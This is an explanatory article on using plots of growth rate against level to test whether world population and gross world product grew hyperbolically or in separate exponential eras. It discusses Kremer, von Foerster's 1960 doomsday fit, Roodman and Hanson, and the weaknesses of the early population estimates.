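# Plotting growth rate against level to test for hyperbolic growth

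## What the plot is meant to decide

A growth-versus-level plot puts a quantity's level at the start of a period on the horizontal axis and its growth rate over that period on the vertical axis. Researchers have drawn such plots mainly for world population and for gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year, adjusted for prices. Both have grown enormously over the past twelve thousand years, and grew far faster in the twentieth century than in antiquity.

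The plot is used to test whether size itself contributed to the speed-up in growth. A larger population has more potential inventors, and inventions can spread from place to place. If that feedback was strong, the growth rate should have risen with the level. The economist Michael Kremer tested this on population in 1993, and later models of world output rest on the same relation. The rival view is that the growth rate stayed roughly constant within long eras, such as the farming era, and rose only when one era gave way to the next.

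### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

The level is the size of the quantity at a given date, such as the world population of about 3 billion in 1960. The growth rate is the proportional increase per year, so adding 30 million people to 3 billion in a year is a growth rate of 1 percent. Most of history has no annual figures, so the growth rate for those periods is an average between two estimates that may be centuries apart. The doubling time, the number of years the level takes to double, is about 70 years at a steady 1 percent a year and about 700 years at 0.1 percent.

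The growth rate is the same at every level under exponential growth, but rises as a positive power of the level under hyperbolic growth. In the simplest hyperbolic case, the rate is strictly proportional to the level, so doubling the level doubles the rate. The table compares this case with exponential growth, with both quantities starting at level 1 and growing at an initial rate of 0.1 percent a year.

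| Level | Exponential: growth rate | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: growth rate | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 693 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1,386 | 0.4% | 750 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2,079 | 0.8% | 875 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 2,773 | 1.6% | 938 |

The hyperbolic quantity first doubles in only 500 years because its growth rate is already rising as it goes from 1 to 2. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling dates approach year 1,000 but never pass it. A single doubling time therefore describes hyperbolic growth badly. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, works through a curve with roughly the dimensions of world population, whose doubling time is 540 years in the year 1000, 490 years in 1100, and 40 years in 2000.

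### The growth law

One equation covers both cases. Write y for the level and let s be a positive constant:

growth rate = s × y^B

The power B is the scale exponent. When B is zero, y^B equals one and growth is exponential at the rate s. When B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and when B is one, the growth rate is strictly proportional to the level. Population biologists use the same equation for animals, usually with B at zero or below, because crowding slows growth. Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, notes that plausible biological mechanisms for a sustained positive power have been hard to find.

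To see where the law leads, recall that the growth rate is the yearly increase, dy/dt, divided by the level. Multiplying both sides by y gives

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Collecting the terms in y on one side and integrating from a starting level y₀ at time zero gives, for any B other than zero,

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

With B above zero, the bracket starts out positive and shrinks by the same amount, sB, every year. It must therefore reach zero, and since the outer power is negative, y goes to infinity as it does so. This is the finite-time singularity, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives its date as

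t_c = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

s × y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, so the number of years remaining is 1 divided by the product of B and that growth rate.

If a quantity starts at level 1, growing at 1 percent a year, and B is 0.5, it reaches the singularity after 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years. After 100 years the level is 4 and the growth rate is 2 percent. After 150 years the level is 16 and the rate is 4 percent, and after 190 years the level is 400 and the rate is 20 percent. With exponential growth from the same start, the level would be only 7.4 after 200 years.

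If B is lowered to 0.1, the singularity moves to year 1,000, and the level after 200 years is 9.3, which would be hard to distinguish from the exponential level of 7.4 using rough historical data. The singularity still arrives because each doubling takes the same fraction of the time the previous one took (about 93 percent here, 50 percent when B is one), and the sum of such a series is finite. Any positive power, however small, is enough to produce a singularity, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

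It therefore matters which version of the hypothesis a test rejects. In a draft of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examined what he named the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, defining it as a growth rate roughly proportional to output. Commenting on the essay, Roodman objected that the important question is whether B exceeds zero, since a B of one half also leads to a singularity. A finding that the growth rate was not strictly proportional to output would therefore not rule out a singularity.

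A growth rate that rises with the level does not guarantee a singularity either. If each doubling of the level adds one percentage point to the growth rate, successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of the first interval, and so on. The sum of these intervals has no limit, so growth keeps accelerating without reaching infinity at any date. Roodman points out that an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee behaves this way. The singularity depends on the growth rate continuing to rise as a power of the level, at levels nobody has yet observed.

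### The 1960 doomsday paper

The best-known application of the law to history is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of most species, but thought that humans might differ because they communicate and can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may cope with its environment better than a smaller one. They therefore modeled the growth rate as rising with a power of population and estimated the exponent from the data.

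They gathered 24 estimates of world population, reaching from about the time of Christ to the middle of the twentieth century, and discarded figures that they suspected of merely repeating other figures. Fitting the solved form of the law by least squares, they obtained

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent 0.99 is 1/B, so B is about 1.01, almost exactly strict proportionality. The date 2026.87 is mid-November 2026, with an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, which gives a range from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The paper prints an error for each of the three fitted numbers, although Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) write in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* that it stated none. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent.

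The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to Yakovenko (2025) in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, and by Halley's account population growth began to slow between 1965 and 1970, within ten years of the paper. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the curve backwards for amusement. It gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. So the law cannot hold at every population level, even if it fits the past two thousand years.

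Even over those two thousand years, the close fit is a weaker test of the growth law than it seems. Von Foerster and his colleagues compared the population levels their formula gives with estimated levels, not growth rates with growth rates. Around the year 1000, the formula implies growth of only about 0.1 percent a year, and a 7 percent error in one level, spread over a century, amounts to 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. The curve could therefore pass close to every estimate even if actual growth in some medieval century was near zero or well above what the law implies.

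### Why a curve against time does not settle it

On ordinary axes, a hyperbola runs nearly flat for centuries and then turns nearly vertical. Most people will divide that shape into a long stagnation and a sudden explosion, and will look for an event that separates the two. Nielsen shows that this division can be an illusion. A hyperbola's growth rate is strictly proportional to its level throughout, and plotting 1 divided by the level turns the curve into a straight falling line with no turning point. But an exponential curve followed for long enough also looks flat and then steep on ordinary axes, so the shape is weak evidence of which law produced it.

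A logarithmic vertical axis is more useful because it shows exponential growth as a straight line. World population since antiquity curves upward on such an axis, which rules out a single exponential. Several exponentials in succession, each steeper than the last, would also curve upward, and a few scattered estimates would not show where one ended and the next began. Halley, who regards human population as the leading example of accelerating growth, accepts that the record up to 1500 could be read as plain exponential growth.

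One can also make the time axis logarithmic, measuring backwards from the supposed singularity. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language companion to his paper, does this for GWP since 10,000 BCE, with 2047 as the end date. The points fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. But one must choose the end date before drawing the plot, and the data constrain it only loosely. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and all three captured the acceleration. When they considered fitting the date along with the other parameters, they found many different curves whose errors differed by no more than a few percent.

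Roodman raised a more general difficulty in the same comment on Garfinkel. Any curve fits any history if the modeller can attribute every discrepancy to an error term without specifying how errors should behave. If the data points stay above the curve for a long stretch and then below it for another, the curve probably has the wrong structure, even if the points lie close to it.

### Taking time off the axis

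The growth law contains no date. It links the growth rate to the level and to nothing else, so one can check it by plotting those two quantities against each other, without solving the equation or guessing when the singularity falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(growth rate) = log s + B × log(level)

When both axes are logarithmic, the law is a straight line with slope B. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues use this to test for hyperbolic growth, taking a sloping line to indicate hyperbolic growth and a horizontal line to indicate exponential growth.

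If a catastrophe had held the world back for a thousand years and growth had then resumed under the old rule, everything after the catastrophe, including the singularity, would move a thousand years to the right on a graph against time. The growth-versus-level plot would have a few stray points from the years of catastrophe, but the later points would return to the original line.

Plotting growth rate against level also makes some details easier to see. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, plotted world population both ways. The plot against time showed the familiar upward curve. The plot of percentage growth against population showed growth below the trend in the intervals containing the two world wars, and negative growth in the interval of the fourteenth-century plague.

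The plot still preserves some information about time. Because the level has mostly risen, the points run from left to right in roughly chronological order, so a new rule that took effect at a certain date will look like one that took effect at a certain level. Nielsen and Yakovenko agree that growth was faster at higher levels, but disagree about whether one unchanged rule produced this pattern. Nielsen plots world population since the first century and sees one hyperbola, with no break at the industrial revolution or anywhere else before about 1950. Yakovenko uses a longer series that begins in 10,000 BCE and sees exponential growth at first, then a slow acceleration, and then a change of regime around 1693, at about 580 million people, after which 1 divided by population falls roughly four times as steeply.

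The plot is meant to decide whether the growth rate rises steadily with the level, or stays constant within eras and changes between them. Roodman describes nearly the same choice, between exponential growth with occasional step changes in the rate and growth that is faster than exponential throughout. If the growth rate rises with the level, forecasters have some reason to expect another great acceleration from the same process. Roodman, who did this work for a foundation that funds research on AI safety, thinks AI is the most plausible channel for it. If the rate instead stays constant within eras, the growth of recent decades is the better guide to future growth until something ends the present era, and those who study AI have to ask whether AI could end it.

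## What each account of history predicts for the plot

If one exponential described all of history, every point on a plot of growth rate against level would sit at the same height. If the growth rate instead followed a power law in the level, the points would rise along a straight line of slope B when both axes are logarithmic, as they are for all the shapes described below. A tenfold increase in the level would then multiply the growth rate by 10 when B is 1, by 3.2 when B is 0.5, and by 1.26 when B is 0.1.

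The local slope is the percentage change in the growth rate per 1 percent change in the level, measured over a stretch of the plot. Under a power law it equals B everywhere, in the Bronze Age as in the twentieth century. This is a demanding prediction, and some smoothly accelerating histories would fail it. For world population before the change of regime that he places around 1693, Yakovenko uses a law with a constant term as well as a proportional one:

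growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + N/N_B)

Here N is population, T is 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million people. While population is far below 390 million, the growth rate stays close to 1/2,800, or 0.036 percent a year. At 390 million the rate is twice that and the local slope is one half, and at much higher levels the slope approaches one. The line therefore starts flat and bends upward. The term proportional to N eventually dominates the growth rate, so this law also has a finite-time singularity, in the year 3130 with these constants. A flat stretch at the left of the plot is compatible with one unchanged rule, though not with a pure power law.

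### Hanson's growth modes

The rival account divides history into growth modes, periods that each have their own roughly constant growth rate. Historians had long described foraging, farming and industry in this way, and economists often treat growth within a single period as exponential. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned the idea into a formal model of GWP, the first he knew of, and he revised it in 2000.

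The simplest version adds up several exponentials:

GWP = c₁e^(r₁t) + c₂e^(r₂t) + c₃e^(r₃t) + …

Each term has its own constant growth rate r and its own starting size c, and the fast terms start out much smaller than the slow ones. The largest term mostly determines the growth rate of the total until a faster term overtakes it. Hanson fitted the sum to 54 estimates of GWP reaching back two million years, and needed four terms because three gave a visibly worse fit. He then tried a second version with three terms and a more flexible way of combining them.

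| Mode | Four-term sum: doubling time | Began to dominate | Three-term version: doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode was the reason for the second version. Hanson could not say what it stood for, and suspected that it was there only because a plain sum switches too quickly from farming to industry. In place of the sum he used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. It combines an old mode x and a new mode z as

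total = (x^p + z^p)^(1/p)

When the power p is 1, the total is the plain sum of the modes. A larger p makes the switch between modes more abrupt, and as p goes to infinity, the total approaches whichever mode is larger. A p below 1 makes the switch more gradual. The best fit had a p of 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labor, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better technology to farms.

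Because the second power is small, the fitted industrial mode can double every 6.3 years, or grow about 11 percent a year, even though GWP in 2000 was doubling only about every 15 years. On this reading, the world was still in the middle of the transition, and the new mode would not outweigh the old one until 2020. Hanson admits that much of the non-farming economy would then have to count as part of the "old" mode, so the labels cannot be taken too literally.

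Both of Hanson's versions follow the estimates closely, with average errors of 1.8 percent for the sum and 1.7 percent for the CES version. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable parameters, compared with at most three for a hyperbola. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a model with twice the parameters ought to fit much better, so a better fit alone proves little.

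Forecasting data not used in the fit is a fairer test. Fitted only to estimates up to 1900, Hanson's four-term sum predicted that GWP would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version, which Hanson preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the industrial transition about forty years too late.

Hanson also drew a growth-versus-level plot, with a horizontal bar for each interval between estimates. He found it noisier than a plot against time, but saw a rough staircase pattern in it.

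### The shape of a single step

The staircase has a more particular shape than the word suggests, and two exponentials are enough to derive it. Suppose that one part of the economy always grows at rate a and another always grows at a faster rate b. Let f be the faster part's share of the total. The total's growth rate g is the average of the two rates, weighted by share:

g = a + (b − a)f

The faster part's share rises over time at the rate

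df/dt = (b − a)f(1 − f)

and the total's growth rate therefore rises each year by

dg/dt = (b − a)² f(1 − f)

So the total accelerates even though neither part does. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, show that for any number of parts, the change in the total's growth rate equals the average change in the parts' growth rates plus the variance of those rates. With two parts growing at constant rates, the average change is zero and the variance is (b − a)² f(1 − f). They found this effect in data from the late 1970s, when countries' growth rates were falling on average, yet world population growth edged up from 1.722 to 1.732 percent because fast-growing countries made up a rising share of the total.

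Dividing dg/dt by g gives the proportional change in the growth rate per year. The level itself changes by the proportion g per year, so dividing by g once more gives the local slope:

local slope = (b − a)² f(1 − f) / g²

In the next table, a is 0.05 percent a year and b is 3 percent, roughly the growth rates of farming and industrial economies respectively. The level is set to 1 when the faster-growing part is a thousandth of the total.

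| Faster part's share | Year | Level | Growth rate | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.053% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 78 | 1.05 | 0.080% | 13.6 |
| 10% | 160 | 1.20 | 0.345% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 234 | 2.2 | 1.525% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 309 | 11.7 | 2.705% | 0.1 |
| 99% | 390 | 121 | 2.971% | 0.01 |

The slope peaks at 14.5, when the faster part is only 1.6 percent of the total and growth is still below 0.1 percent a year. As the faster part's share rises from 1 to 50 percent, the growth rate rises 19-fold while the level little more than doubles. The growth rate then only doubles as the share rises to 99 percent, while the level rises 54-fold. The step is therefore steep at first and then flattens over several doublings of the level, whereas a power law has the same slope throughout.

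The steepness of the step depends only on how much faster the new mode is. The peak slope is (b − a)²/(4ab), or roughly b/(4a) when b is much larger than a. If the new mode is less than about six times as fast as the old one, the slope never exceeds one. A history with many such small steps could therefore look like a power law, especially in noisy data. Hanson's four-term sum contains one such step, from the 58-year mode to the 15-year mode, with a peak slope of about 0.5.

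The same formula holds in the CES version, except that f becomes the new mode's weight in the combination and the whole slope is multiplied by p. With Hanson's fitted values, the slope reaches almost 150 in the transition to farming but only about 3.3 in the transition to industry. The industrial mode's weight takes about 430 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 40 years in a plain sum with the same growth rates. A transition that slow would leave a long rising stretch on the plot, and a few points from it could easily be mistaken for hyperbolic growth. Enough points should still show the curve flattening, since the slope drops below 0.1 by the time the two modes have equal weight.

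### Does growth depend on the date or on the economy?

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected to the sum of exponentials. He argued that, taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, already existed in the distant past and took time to become measurable. He also saw no framework behind it in which the present state of the economy, rather than the date, determines what happens next, as there is behind a power law.

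Arithmetic supports the first complaint. A sector that grows 3 percent a year grows a billionfold in about 690 years. If it supported a billion people in 1900, it would have supported one person around 1210 and less than one before that. Something must have started the sector at some date, and the sum of exponentials does not explain what.

The second complaint is easier to answer. Roodman himself notes that Hanson's sum can be derived from a system of linear differential equations. In the simplest such system, each part of the economy grows at its own fixed rate, so future growth depends on the current sizes of the parts and not on the date. Total output alone is not enough to predict growth in this model, since two worlds with the same output but different shares would grow at different rates. That may well be true of some periods. Christiano, who generally favors continuous acceleration,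 suggested thinking of early food supply as the sum of "food we find" and "food we make". If the first hardly grew and the second grew steadily, the growth rate of the total would jump once people made a large share of what they ate. He thought this was a sound argument for a jump at the start of farming, but knew of no equally convincing argument for a jump in the ten thousand years since.

Hanson offers a different explanation of the jumps, which also addresses the missing start dates. A new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The growth rate would then be a step function of the level. As with a power law, a catastrophe would delay growth without shifting the curve on the plot, so the next jump would come later but at the same level.

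In a variant of this explanation, the chance per year of discovering the next mode is h × y, where y is the size of the economy and h is a constant. In an era that grows at rate g, the expected number of discoveries by the time the economy reaches size y is about h × y / g, because the sizes in all past years of exponential growth add up to about y / g. The expected number reaches one when y = g/h, or g = h × y. An era that grows ten times faster therefore tends to last until the economy is ten times larger. The growth rate is constant within each era, but the points at the ends of eras fall near a line of slope one. Size drives the speed-up in this history as much as in Kremer's, but the growth rate rises in jumps.

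Roodman's objection remains partly unanswered, because neither reply includes a prediction of how much faster the next mode should be. He had not seen a simple set of differential equations whose solutions produce episodic growth, and said that finding one interested him.

### When the points are an era apart

Observations of any sequence of ever faster growth modes will fall along a rising line if they are far enough apart. If output doubles D times during each mode, and the growth rate doubles k times from each mode to the next, then points taken one per mode, at the same stage of each, lie on a straight line of slope k/D. Growth that followed a power law with B equal to k/D would produce the same line.

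Hanson's numbers give slopes of this kind. In his CES version, GWP doubled 8.9 times during hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the move to farming, a ratio of 0.89. GWP doubled 7.6 times during farming, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times with the move to industry, a ratio of 0.95. The second ratio leaves out the large growth in output during the slow transition to industry. The four-term sum, which treats part of that growth as a separate mode, gives ratios of 0.93, 0.52 and 0.59. All of these values are well above zero, so someone who had only a point or two from each mode would conclude that growth was hyperbolic, although Hanson's model consists entirely of exponentials.

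The two accounts can also lead to similar forecasts. Hanson calculated that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, the new mode would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Roodman points out that a continuing series of such revolutions ends in a singularity, because each mode lasts a small fraction of the time the previous one did. But Hanson expected physical limits to end the sequence within a few decades of the next transition. The pattern is also a poor guide to timing. When Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would add as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, he got dates of 1976 or 1996 for the next transition, both already past when he revised the paper.

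The hypotheses differ mainly in what happens between the jumps. The farming era is the best place to test them, because output doubled more than seven times during it in Hanson's fit. If the growth rate was proportional to output, it should have risen about 190-fold over those doublings. With a B of 0.5, it should have risen 14-fold. If farming was a single growth mode, the rate should not have risen at all until industry began to matter. Differences this large ought to show up even in poor data, provided there are enough separate estimates within the era.

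### Slowdowns and ceilings within an era

A history of separate eras need not consist of exponentials. Garfinkel mentions two other possibilities in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. One is a series of S-curves, in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough lets it surge again. The standard equation for an S-curve is

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

where r is the growth rate at low levels and K is the carrying capacity, the highest level that the era's methods can support. On ordinary axes this is a straight line sloping down to zero at K. On logarithmic axes it is nearly flat at first and then plunges. The growth rate is still three quarters of r when the level is a quarter of K, then falls to half of r at half of K, and to a tenth of r at 90 percent of K. Most of the slowdown therefore takes place in the last two doublings before the ceiling.

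Yakovenko rejects a single S-curve for world population because growth after 3000 BCE was faster than exponential. A series of S-curves can accommodate this, since each breakthrough raises both the maximum growth rate (r) and the carrying capacity (K). The plot then looks like a saw: the growth rate falls within each era, and each new era starts at a higher rate than the last one did. Estimates from early in each era would not distinguish this pattern from Hanson's flat bands. Estimates from just before a transition could, because growth under an S-curve should be close to zero by then.

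The other possibility is that growth within each era was too irregular to follow any curve, but stayed below a rough maximum set by the era's methods. Garfinkel considered this the most likely of the non-hyperbolic accounts. Wars, epidemics and bad harvests would scatter the points below a maximum that is flat within an era and steps up between eras. An era's average growth rate would then depend on how often such setbacks occurred as well as on the maximum, so the highest rates are more informative. If they rise steadily with the level within an era, the maximum was not flat.

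The highest points on the plot could rise from left to right even if the ceiling never moved, because ancient estimates tend to be much further apart than recent ones. An average over a thousand years mixes good centuries with bad ones and will usually fall well below the ceiling, while an average over fifty years may come close to it. The account is also hard to refute, because it allows almost any pattern of growth below the ceiling. Christiano similarly complained that the more a model can accommodate by adding unspecified revolutions, the closer it comes to predicting only that growth sometimes accelerates.

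### The signatures side by side

History may also have followed different rules at different times. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fits three hyperbolas, which would appear on the plot as separate lines of slope one. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* suggests that perfect data might show continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct growth modes in others. The table shows the pattern each account predicts in its pure form, on logarithmic axes and without measurement error.

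| Account | Shape of the plot | Local slope | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | Flat line | Zero everywhere | A lasting rise in the growth rate |
| Power law | Straight rising line | B everywhere | A flat stretch lasting several doublings of the level |
| Constant plus proportional term | Flat line that bends upward | Rises from zero toward one | A rise that flattens out again at higher levels |
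| Separate exponential modes | Flat bands joined by steps | Near zero within a mode; high early in a large step, then falling | A growth rate that rises steadily within an era |
| Series of S-curves | Segments that slope down, each starting higher than the last | Negative within an era, with a jump between eras | No slowdown before a transition |
| Irregular growth under a maximum | Cloud of points below a stepped ceiling | No stable value | Highest growth rates that rise steadily within an era, over intervals of equal length |

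## Choosing a population or output series

Telling these shapes apart requires several independent estimates from within the farming era, and few exist. World population has the longest record, but most of the commonly used figures for years before 1900 come from a single book published in 1978. The main alternative is GWP, but researchers built almost all of the early GWP figures from the same population figures.

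### Where the population figures come from

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer used the ecologist Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE, which put the population at 125,000 in 1,000,000 BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For 10,000 BCE to 1900 he used the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and after that mainly United Nations figures. Roodman uses the same sources up to 1500, then figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

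Joining two sources can produce a false growth rate. Deevey's estimate of 3.34 million people for 25,000 BCE and McEvedy and Jones's 4 million for 10,000 BCE imply growth of 0.0012 percent a year. Kremer instead used Deevey's estimates for both dates and got 0.0031 percent. His method is safer because a consistent difference between two sources does not affect growth rates computed within either one.

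The oldest population figures are the least reliable. Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer estimates, including one of 500,000 people between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BCE. Roodman checked the calculation behind that estimate, which multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometers by 0.28 people per square kilometer. The product is 9.65 million, about twenty times the published figure. He also doubted an estimate of 20,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE, because the genetic evidence for it concerns only the breeding population from which modern people descend, not everyone alive at the time.

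Estimates for the deep past still vary widely. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a set of graduate course notes, has humanity growing from 10,000 foragers to 200 million farmers to 10 billion people over 75,000 years. If the whole population started at 10,000 and reached 4 million by 10,000 BCE, it grew by an average of almost 0.01 percent a year. That is three times Kremer's rate for 25,000 to 10,000 BCE and about twenty times his rate for the period before that. Roodman prefers to begin in 10,000 BCE for a different reason. He suspects that language, which appeared some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how technology accumulates.

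The figures after 10,000 BCE are not much more reliable. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones made their estimates. Where an early census existed, they worked backward from it. Elsewhere they gave similar places identical growth rates, or judged how many people a certain kind of economy could support. For Burma they cited one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, yet their estimates go back to 400 BCE. According to Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, they based their estimates for the time before farming partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

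Many of their figures also rise in suspiciously round steps. England gains 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700, and Austria gains 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. Equal additions to a growing population mean a falling growth rate, so rounding alone would make Austria's points slope downward on a logarithmic plot of growth rate against level.

### How large the errors are

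The most widely used error ranges come from HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which Dutch researchers built to reconstruct past land use. The ranges are given in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* by Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), who based them partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgment. The table applies their percentages to Kremer's population figures and to Roodman's figure for 2000.

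| Year | Population (millions) | HYDE error range | Range in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | ±95% | 0.2–7.8 |
| 1 CE | 170 | ±75% | 43–298 |
| 1700 | 610 | ±25% | 458–763 |
| 1800 | 900 | ±10% | 810–990 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | ±5% | 1,544–1,706 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | ±1% | 6,016–6,138 |

Roodman uses an uncertainty of 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give much the same range elsewhere in their paper, from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million. As Roodman notes, they do not state how likely the true value is to lie within these ranges. The ranges are also lopsided on a logarithmic axis. For 1 CE, the lower end is a quarter of the central estimate, while the upper end is less than double it.

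An error in one population figure changes two growth rates, because the figure ends one interval and begins the next. The figure for 1 CE matters most, since it separates the first ten thousand years of farming from the centuries before 1500. The next table varies the figure for 1 CE and keeps Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1500 (425 million) fixed.

| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 CE to 1500 | Later rate divided by earlier |
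|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million (50% lower) | 0.031% | 0.107% | 3.5 |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 |
| 231 million (36% higher) | 0.041% | 0.041% | 1.0 |
| 255 million (50% higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 |

With Kremer's population figure for 1 CE, growth sped up after that date. If the true population was 50 percent higher, growth slowed down. If it was 36 percent higher, or 231 million, growth in the 10,000 years before 1 CE and the 1,500 years after it is indistinguishable from a single exponential. The later growth rate changes far more than the earlier one because the same error is spread over fewer years. An error of 36 percent is quite possible, since the published estimates for 1 CE that Klein Goldewijk and colleagues found range from 27 percent below their own to 42 percent above it.

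Christiano raised this problem in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He thought the figure for 1 CE could be off by a factor of two or more, enough to rule out any conclusion about whether growth sped up between the two periods. But he did not count this as evidence against continuous acceleration, because discarding the figures removes one data point in favor of acceleration and also one of the main data points against it, the slow growth between 1 CE and 1500.

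Other errors matter less. If every early figure were too low by the same percentage, the points would shift left, but growth rates within the period would not change. The average growth rate from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE is also fairly robust, since halving or doubling the accepted starting population of 4 million changes it by only 0.007 percentage points a year. The growth rates of individual millennia are much less certain.

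Kremer argued that random errors would work against his hypothesis. If an estimate is too low, growth over the following interval looks too fast, so low levels become associated with high growth. This holds if the errors are independent of one another and of the true population. Guinnane objects that McEvedy and Jones's rounding already violates that condition. A more serious problem, as Kremer acknowledged, would be figures that reflect their authors' own theory of population growth.

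### The charge of circularity

Kremer's data has seven population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE: 4, 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. As far as Garfinkel could tell, they ultimately come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. If Garfinkel is right, all seven reflect one guess about prehistory. The steady growth from 4000 to 1000 BCE is consistent with that, since population roughly doubles in each of the three millennia, growing between 0.062 and 0.069 percent a year.

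Kremer had anticipated the general objection. He replied that if McEvedy and Jones had an implicit theory, it was not his. In their account, population rises after a major advance such as farming, then levels off until the next one. Figures invented to fit that theory would show growth in steps, and filling gaps by assuming exponential growth would also make it harder to find a growth rate that rises with population. Finding such a rise in their data would therefore be more impressive.

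The reply holds for gaps in a period when growth was really accelerating, but smoothing has the opposite effect when the true history contained a plateau. Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones as preferring a low estimate for 1 CE because a figure 100 million below the agreed one for 1000 fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". With 170 million in 1 CE and 265 million in 1000, growth averages 0.044 percent a year, slightly above the 0.037 percent of the preceding ten thousand years. If they had also put the population in 1 CE at 265 million, growth would have been 0.042 percent a year before that date and zero for the next thousand years. By choosing the smoother curve, they removed a possible plateau that would have counted against Kremer.

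Estimating population from the type of economy introduces another circularity. Kremer's model assumes that technology determined how many people the land could support. Where McEvedy and Jones inferred population from the technology they thought a society had, their data already contains that assumption. Guinnane makes a similar point about economists who use these population figures to measure economic development.

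The figures could be biased for or against Kremer's law, depending on what really happened, so the early points are weak evidence for his law and equally weak evidence for constant growth within the farming era.

### Why the other series are not independent checks

Several other series seem to offer a way to check these figures, but they mostly share the same sources.

| Series | Period | Main sources for early population |
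|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1,000,000 BCE–1990 | Deevey; McEvedy and Jones |
| Jones | 25,000 BCE–2000 | Kremer |
| De Long (output) | 1,000,000 BCE–2000 | Kremer |
| Maddison | From 1 CE | McEvedy and Jones, with revisions |
| Roodman | 1,000,000 BCE–2019 | Deevey; McEvedy and Jones |
| HYDE | 10,000 BCE–2015 | McEvedy and Jones; Livi-Bacci; Maddison |

Copying a series can also introduce errors. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took Kremer's figures but used the 1990 population for the year 2000, because his model needed periods of 25 years. Growth computed from the altered series is about 0.9 percent a year between 1980 and 2000, while the actual rate was about 1.6 percent.

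By Guinnane's count, Maddison changed 23 percent of McEvedy and Jones's country estimates for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, another source for HYDE, took his early figures from Jean-Noël Biraben. Biraben, whose figures do not come from McEvedy and Jones, also collected published numbers, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past.

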